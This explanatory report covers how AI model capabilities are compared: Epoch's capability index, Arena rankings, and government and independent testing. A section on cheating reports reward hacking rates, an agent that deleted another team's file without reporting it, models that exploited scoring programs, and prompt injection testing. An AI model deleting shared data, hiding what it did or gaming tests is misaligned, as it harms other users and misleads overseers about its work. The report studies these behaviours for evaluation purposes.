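Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 results, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The gap between two models' scores, together with a test's slope, predicts how far apart the models would be on that test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

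On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). How much a five-point lead changes benchmark scores depends on the benchmark's slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and WeirdML's slope, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 58% and GPT-6 Astra about 48%. With ARC-AGI's slope, they would score 70% and 45%.

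According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. That relationship may not hold at a score of 174, which is 24 points above the upper reference model, when the two reference models are only 20 points apart.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. That follows from the choice of the logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others while leaving most models in the same order, so the order is more reliable than the distances between models.

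### From single estimates to probabilities

The 2025 method gave one best estimate of each model's ability. Its error bars showed how far that ability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, so they can't be converted into a probability that one model is better than another. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope.

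The formula relating ability to score is unchanged, but the statistical model now accounts for noise explicitly. In this model, real scores scatter around the predicted score by an amount that is estimated separately for each benchmark and shrinks near 0% and 100%. The estimates use no information about an AI model's developer, release date or training compute.

The software then generates thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the scores better turn up more often. A model's ECI is its average ability across the sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the proportion of sets in which its ability is higher. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude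 Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed scores by only about one point on average.

The Bayesian version also handles groups of models that no scores connect better than the older procedure, whose penalty could put such groups in an arbitrary order without warning the reader. The new version initially allows abilities to lie anywhere in a very wide range, so the interval for the difference between two unconnected models should be extremely wide.

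On 17 November Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released that day, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A rough tie on this scale leaves the order of two models uncertain. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If two models had intervals of that width and independent errors, a one-point lead would mean a 77% chance that the leading model was really more capable. The chance would be 93% for a two-point lead and 99% for a three-point lead.

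The Artificial Analysis index, another composite, does separate the two models, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62. The two indices also differ on older models. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5, at 59, about two points above GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch AI considers GPT-6 Astra more likely to be the more capable model. These differences come from the choice of tests and settings as well as the statistics, so the uncertainty about which model is "more capable" is larger than either index's margin of error.

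### Scores from mixed test conditions

The formula assumes that a score depends only on the model and the benchmark, but scores also depend on the scaffold, the token budget and the effort setting. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their outside data were generally not tested with the same scaffold.

Effort settings can change a model's ECI considerably. Epoch AI's data for an earlier version of the index put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and at 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. The model's score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 36% to 78%. The 4.4-point difference in ECI is nearly as large as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI now publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. This treats developers alike in one respect, but it favours models tested at more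 settings.

A favourable scaffold has a similar effect. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, raising a score from 50% to 60% adds 5 ECI points if that score is considered alone, though the model's other scores would dilute the error. The Bayesian version can also estimate how noisy a benchmark's results are and give noisy ones less weight, but it cannot detect that one laboratory's scores are consistently too high.

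Developers' selective reporting could bias the index in the same direction. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. But for a new model, most of the available results may come from its developer.

### One number for many skills

Two models with the same ECI can score very differently on a particular test. In the earlier data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of reasoning and GPT-5 nano at medium effort both had an ECI of about 139.2, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude got 58% and GPT-5 nano got 74%.

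This difference fits a broader pattern that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 while looking for the combinations of benchmarks that best explained how models' scores varied. Two combinations accounted for most of the variation. One was general ability, much as the index measures it. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

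One remedy is to calculate a separate score for each field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives three scores for GPT-6 Astra and compares two of them with those of its closest rival.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ECI | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Mathematics | 170 (a record) | not given |

Someone choosing a coding model would prefer Fable 5.1 on these figures, although Astra leads overall.

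A statistical model can also estimate several abilities at once. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four weights:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Here g is the score that random guessing would get, each a is an ability, each w is the weight the benchmark gives to that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The four axes that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks done by agents, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version.

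The drawback is that it needs much more data. The lab had filled only 6% of its table of models and benchmarks, and the method had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. The lab therefore assumed that a new release in a family, such as the next Claude Opus, is probably better than the last. It had also included groups of people as test-takers, and it required experts to be at least as good as average people at everything. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four still placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently.

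Some axes also provide little information about current models. No frontier model had scores on the benchmarks that best define the axis for older question-answering, so the newest models' positions on it came from the assumptions.

For the invented models, extra axes would resolve the contradiction between M and N, but A and B could no longer be compared from their scores alone. If X measures mathematics and Y measures coding, M is better at mathematics and N is better at coding. A's 80% then describes only its mathematics, and B's 40% only its coding. To compare them, a reader would need either more scores or evidence from other models that the two skills usually go together.

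### Splitting a benchmark in two

The index uses whole-benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty therefore roughly doubles its weight, even though it adds no new answers.

The choice of what counts as a separate benchmark slightly favours models that are good at whatever the collection covers most. Suppose a model's mathematics score implies an ability of 2 units, its coding score implies 1, and both count equally. The average is 1.5. If the mathematics benchmark is split into two that each imply an ability of 2, the average rises to 1.67. That is a difference of about 4 ECI points, though it would be much smaller for a model with dozens of scores.

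Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the formula to individual questions. Each question then has its own difficulty and counts once, whichever benchmark it belongs to. This approach can also use questions that appear in more than one test, as exam designers do. Luo and colleagues' analysis of BIG-Bench Hard shows that the approach works when models' answers to individual questions are available. Those answers are not available for many benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores to include a wider variety of tests.

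Individual results don't remove the uncertainty when there is little data. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results in which four differently shaped trends in AI progress fitted equally well but gave different forecasts.

### New models with few scores

People usually most want to compare the newest models, which have the fewest scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing. Scores outside that range still count towards the model's ECI, but they provide much less information about its ability.

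Four scores can place a model's ECI within about 1.6 points either way on benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope, or about 4.1 points with WeirdML's. These are rough 90% intervals, assuming that scores near 50% scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ARC-AGI's slope, one such score gives a standard error of about 1.9 ECI points, and four reduce it to just under 1. Both intervals also assume that the benchmarks' difficulties are known exactly, which is not true of new benchmarks.

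Perfect scores cause a separate problem because the formula has no finite ability for a score of 100%. Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. If it used 99% instead, the ability implied by that score alone would be 11 ECI points lower on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. The model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice still matters to the index. The problem is likely to grow as leading models get perfect scores on more tests.

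A model's ECI can also change after release, because the index estimates all models and benchmarks together and any new result can shift existing scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee wrote about it and 169 in November. A reader who compared the older figure with Fable 5.2's 174 would have seen a lead of 8 points instead of 5. It is safest to compare scores taken from the index on the same day.

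### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own capability index, which is based on Epoch AI's version of the Rosetta Stone method but combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes by an outside writer, describes how Anthropic introduced the index in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. Models with almost the same pretraining loss had quite different scores on this index.

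Some models have scores on both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's. The next table shows two versions of Epoch AI's figures, from 2025 and 2026, beside the figures for Anthropic's index in oaoage's summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Epoch AI, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) | 130 |
| o1 | 140.7 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | 149 |

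Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scales look alike. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and their figures for o1 agree closely. For o3, Anthropic's figure is about 2 points above Epoch AI's 2026 figure and just outside the 90% interval for that figure. Epoch AI's figure for o3 rose by almost 3 points between versions, though the two versions may use different effort settings.

These gaps are small compared with the 14 to 19 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, but they are as large as many gaps between leading models. If one developer's model scored 172 on Anthropic's index and another's scored 170 on Epoch AI's, a reader could not tell which was more capable. The indices use different benchmarks, so they weight skills such as coding differently, and outsiders can't repeat the internal tests to find out how much this affects the scores.

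Converting one index into the other would also require linking them through models that appear on both. The three models in the table would be a poor basis for this, since the most capable of them scores about 27 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's scale. A better conversion would need recent models from several developers, scored on both indices at the same effort settings.

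## Who can give every model the same test, and what does that leave unsettled?

Linking estimates how two models would compare on a test they haven't both taken. If an outside organisation can run both models, it can give them the same test and measure the difference directly. Research groups, companies and governments now do this for many leading models, though they disagree about what counts as the same test.

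### How an outside test works

Epoch AI runs its own tests with Inspect, an open-source program that gives tasks to models and records what they do. On GPQA Diamond, every model gets the same questions, prompt and scoring rule. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and averages the scores. Readers have to pass a check that blocks bots before they can open its logs of the answers, which makes the questions less likely to end up in training data.

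The settings still differ in temperature, which Epoch AI leaves at each model's default, so one model may choose its words more randomly than another. Using a single temperature for all models would look more equal, but it could hurt the results of a model whose developer intended a different one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compares American and Chinese models using the same tests. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. For agent tasks, CAISI ran every model in the same scaffold, Inspect's "ReAct" agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Within each benchmark, every model had the same token budget. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick ones that suited a conclusion. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own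 GPQA Diamond score to check that it had set up the model properly.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
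| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the first three. DeepSeek's own reported results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI judged it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

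One possible reason for the difference is that DeepSeek's model had seen material like the public tests in training. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. But the gap is about as wide on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a public training platform, so the model may simply be weaker at these kinds of work. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that benchmark from a subset of the tasks.)

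CAISI got one number per model by fitting Ho and colleagues' formula, with every slope set to 1, to the results on individual tasks. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the one set of puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of about 28 points. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

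Common tests also allow a fairer comparison of costs. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, although its list price for new input tokens was more than twice as high. Across the benchmarks, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### Testing whether models cheat

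Outside organisations also test how models behave. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks with private test items. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to complete a task instead of doing the work properly.

In the test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

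| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank is uncertain relative to Gemini 4 Neon, but not relative to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

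Cheating can distort tests of ability, even though cheating rates do not measure ability themselves. Suppose two models can each honestly solve half the tasks in a benchmark, and one of them cheats successfully on a fifth of the rest. The model that cheats scores 60% and the other scores 50%, even though they are equally capable and took the same test under the same conditions.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the logs of its agent tests, and found that some models had cheated by obtaining a solution and others by exploiting the way the program scored their work. Readers can't find such cases when a tester publishes only the final scores.

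### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

A shared scaffold can lower some models' scores, because developers train their models to work with particular tools. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) is an older example. The Canadian institute tested 11 models on 16 benchmarks, using Inspect's ReAct agent for the agent tasks. All the models did poorly on SWE-bench Verified, and the institute concluded that such work needs a specialised scaffold. A year later, the four models in CAISI's comparison scored 73% to 81% on that benchmark with a ReAct agent. A plain scaffold no longer prevents good results, but it could still change the order of two models with close scores.

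The alternative is to test each model in the scaffold that suits it best, often its developer's own. That shows more of what the model can do, but the score then describes the model and the software around it together. The next table gives invented scores for two models, R and S.

| | Standard scaffold | R's own scaffold | S's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Model S | 57% | 52% | 70% |

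R leads by 3 points in the standard scaffold, but S leads by 6 when each model has its own. A programmer choosing between the two companies' finished coding tools should go by the second comparison. The first is more useful to a company adding either model to software it has already written, provided that software resembles the standard scaffold. S does well with the tools its developer trained it to use. S's scaffold is not simply better, because R gains only 2 points from it.

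A standard scaffold that resembles one developer's tools will therefore give that developer's models an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

People who test for dangerous abilities have a further reason to look for the best scaffold: they want to know the most that a model could do for a skilled attacker, and a poor scaffold could make a dangerous model look safe. But it is not obvious when to stop improving a scaffold. If a tester spends a month on one model and a day on another, the gap between the models' scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Spending the same time on each model reduces this problem. Testers with enough resources can also publish scores from both the standard scaffold and the best one they found.

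### Ranking models by votes

Requests such as "help me write a difficult letter" have no answer key. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compares models on such requests by having its visitors vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would favour models that had weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and games:

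P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Each π is a positive number representing a model's strength. A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two thirds of their contests. If ability is the logarithm of strength, this is the same logistic curve as in the benchmark formula, with the opponent's ability replacing the test's difficulty.

The formula can rank models that have never been compared directly. Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, have each been compared with a third model, M. A won 60% of its votes against M, so A is 1.5 times as strong as M (60/40). B won 75%, so B is three times as strong as M (75/25). B is therefore twice as strong as A and should beat it 67% of the time. On Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength, B leads by 120 points. With 1,000 votes each for A against M and B against M, the 95% margin of error on that lead is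 about 33 points. In practice, software estimates every model's strength from all the votes at once.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such rankings depend on a chain of opponents connecting every pair of models, as a chain of scores does with benchmarks. The requests also have to stay similar. If A beat M mostly at writing poems, and B met M mostly on computer code, the two results do not show whether A or B is better at either task.

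The mix of requests on Arena has changed. Singh and colleagues found that Russian requests rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena withdraws keeps a rating based on the older mix. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. B would lead D by 382 points if all their votes came from the first kind, but by only 35 if the votes were split evenly, because B would then win 55% of them. Withdrawing D before the second kind of task became common changed the order of the simulated models.

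Votes also measure which answer a visitor prefers, and that may not be the more accurate or capable one. Arena's visitors are not a random sample of users. Singh and colleagues mention a set of 33,000 conversations from the site that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that refer to Chaucer.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. Arena let developers enter several unnamed versions of a model before release, see their scores, and make public only the version they liked best. In early 2025 the researchers counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward.

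This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. The score of a model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical versions would score on average about two standard errors, or 22 points, above its true level.

The researchers tested this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is true but does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

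Arena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. In one place their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and found that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high.

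The larger figures apply when the versions differ. In that case, voters do prefer the best-scoring version, and Arena considers it good that its site helps developers find it. But that version may be better only at winning votes. Meta's entry in April 2025 was an extreme case. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a customised version, optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the version of Llama 4 that Meta had released to the public.

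Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of contests, while the start-up Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give visitors better answers. According to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also reweights the votes so that unequal exposure does not bias the scores. But reweighting cannot make up for missing votes, and a model with a tenth of the votes has a margin of error about three times as wide.

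Exposure also lets developers collect the requests sent to their models. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site. The copy whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but it did no better on the MMLU exam questions, scoring 65.9% against the first copy's 66.5%. Arena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so they do not prove a gain in human votes. They are still good evidence that a developer can improve a model on Arena's kind of request without improving it in general.

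Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and they disclose this. Both their paper and Arena's reply therefore come from interested parties.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It keeps a public list of retired models and logs changes to its methods. If a developer tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. If a developer wants a score at launch for a model that is only in early release on the site, it must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will make public. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

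### Tests between laboratories

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and both published their findings that August.

The exercise produced results that neither company could have obtained from its own models alone, but it did not produce a ranking. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, one model gives 25 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and another gives 50 right and 40 wrong. The second model wins if only right answers count, but if each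 wrong answer loses a point, the first wins by 20 to 10.

Each company also had more experience with its own models, and had designed its tests while working on those models. A swap like this is most useful for finding faults that a developer has overlooked. To compare ability fairly, the companies would have to agree on the tests and settings in advance.

Developers have not kept their methods constant even for their own models. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified score over 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. Developers could agree on one method for each public benchmark and rerun their older models with it. They could also give each new model to an outside tester before release, with a promise to publish the results whatever they are. Car makers already work with a similar system, Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash ratings since 1997. It revises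 its tests from time to time and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

Official guidance exists, but following it is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. In separate guidance, NIST warns that models may have learned to exploit loopholes during reinforcement learning, so evaluators increasingly need to look for loopholes in their own tasks. A common reporting standard would let readers see whether two laboratories' scores are comparable, though it would not make them comparable.

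### What outside testers cannot reach

Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run. This excludes models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. Kaplan's loss curve for Anthropic, for instance, includes three unreleased models that have no public independent scores.

Some testers now work inside the laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

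METR has access to both companies, so it could in principle give one test to unreleased models from each. But if a company regards a model's size, token use or exact score as confidential, the published report could confirm that a test took place and redact the figures needed for a comparison. A delay would also make the report less useful, since people usually choose between models in the weeks after release.

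Government testers sometimes get versions of models that the public cannot use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with cybersecurity safeguards disabled, and notes that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Disabling them is sensible for measuring risk, but a customer would get a different result. The tests also covered only three models, all from OpenAI, so they cannot show how those models compare with Anthropic's or Google's. AISI and CAISI jointly tested models from different companies and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same preliminary cybersecurity tests.

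Keeping test questions private is harder with closed models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, so it did not have to send its questions to DeepSeek. A closed model usually runs on servers that its developer controls or has approved, so a tester has to trust the developer not to keep the questions for training. The ARC-AGI-2 set is called "semi-private" partly because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks during such testing.

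Private questions are also hard for outsiders to check. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes logs for only 10 public questions.

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more models, more runs and higher effort settings. At Claude Fable 5.2's cost per task on FrontierCode 2.0 at its highest effort setting, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $112,000 for one model. Lowering the effort setting saves the most money, but the results then understate what the best models can do.

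### Who pays for the tests

Independent testers need money, and taking it from AI developers creates a conflict of interest. The best-known case is Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI secretly funded the benchmark's development. After the funding became public, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI was holding some back for independent checks.

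Funding alone would not change a score, because a program marks most of the answers, but access to the problems could. A company that can see them can practise on similar ones, even if it never trains on the problems themselves, and its competitors cannot. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but its greater access gives readers a reason to doubt a small lead by an OpenAI model on FrontierMath. Results on the held-back problems are better evidence.

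Epoch AI says that most of its benchmarking is funded by philanthropic grants and donations, along with some commissioned work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, and its tracker includes Nvidia's models. So far Gray Swan has not hidden poor results for those models. Faisal reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases.

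A government-funded evaluator can avoid depending on developers, but it can have other interests. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it concluded that they were eight months ahead. That result is more credible because CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance and published scores on which DeepSeek's model did well. Readers can also check part of it, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight and most of the nine benchmarks are public. But nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench test, where the gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 was 34 points.
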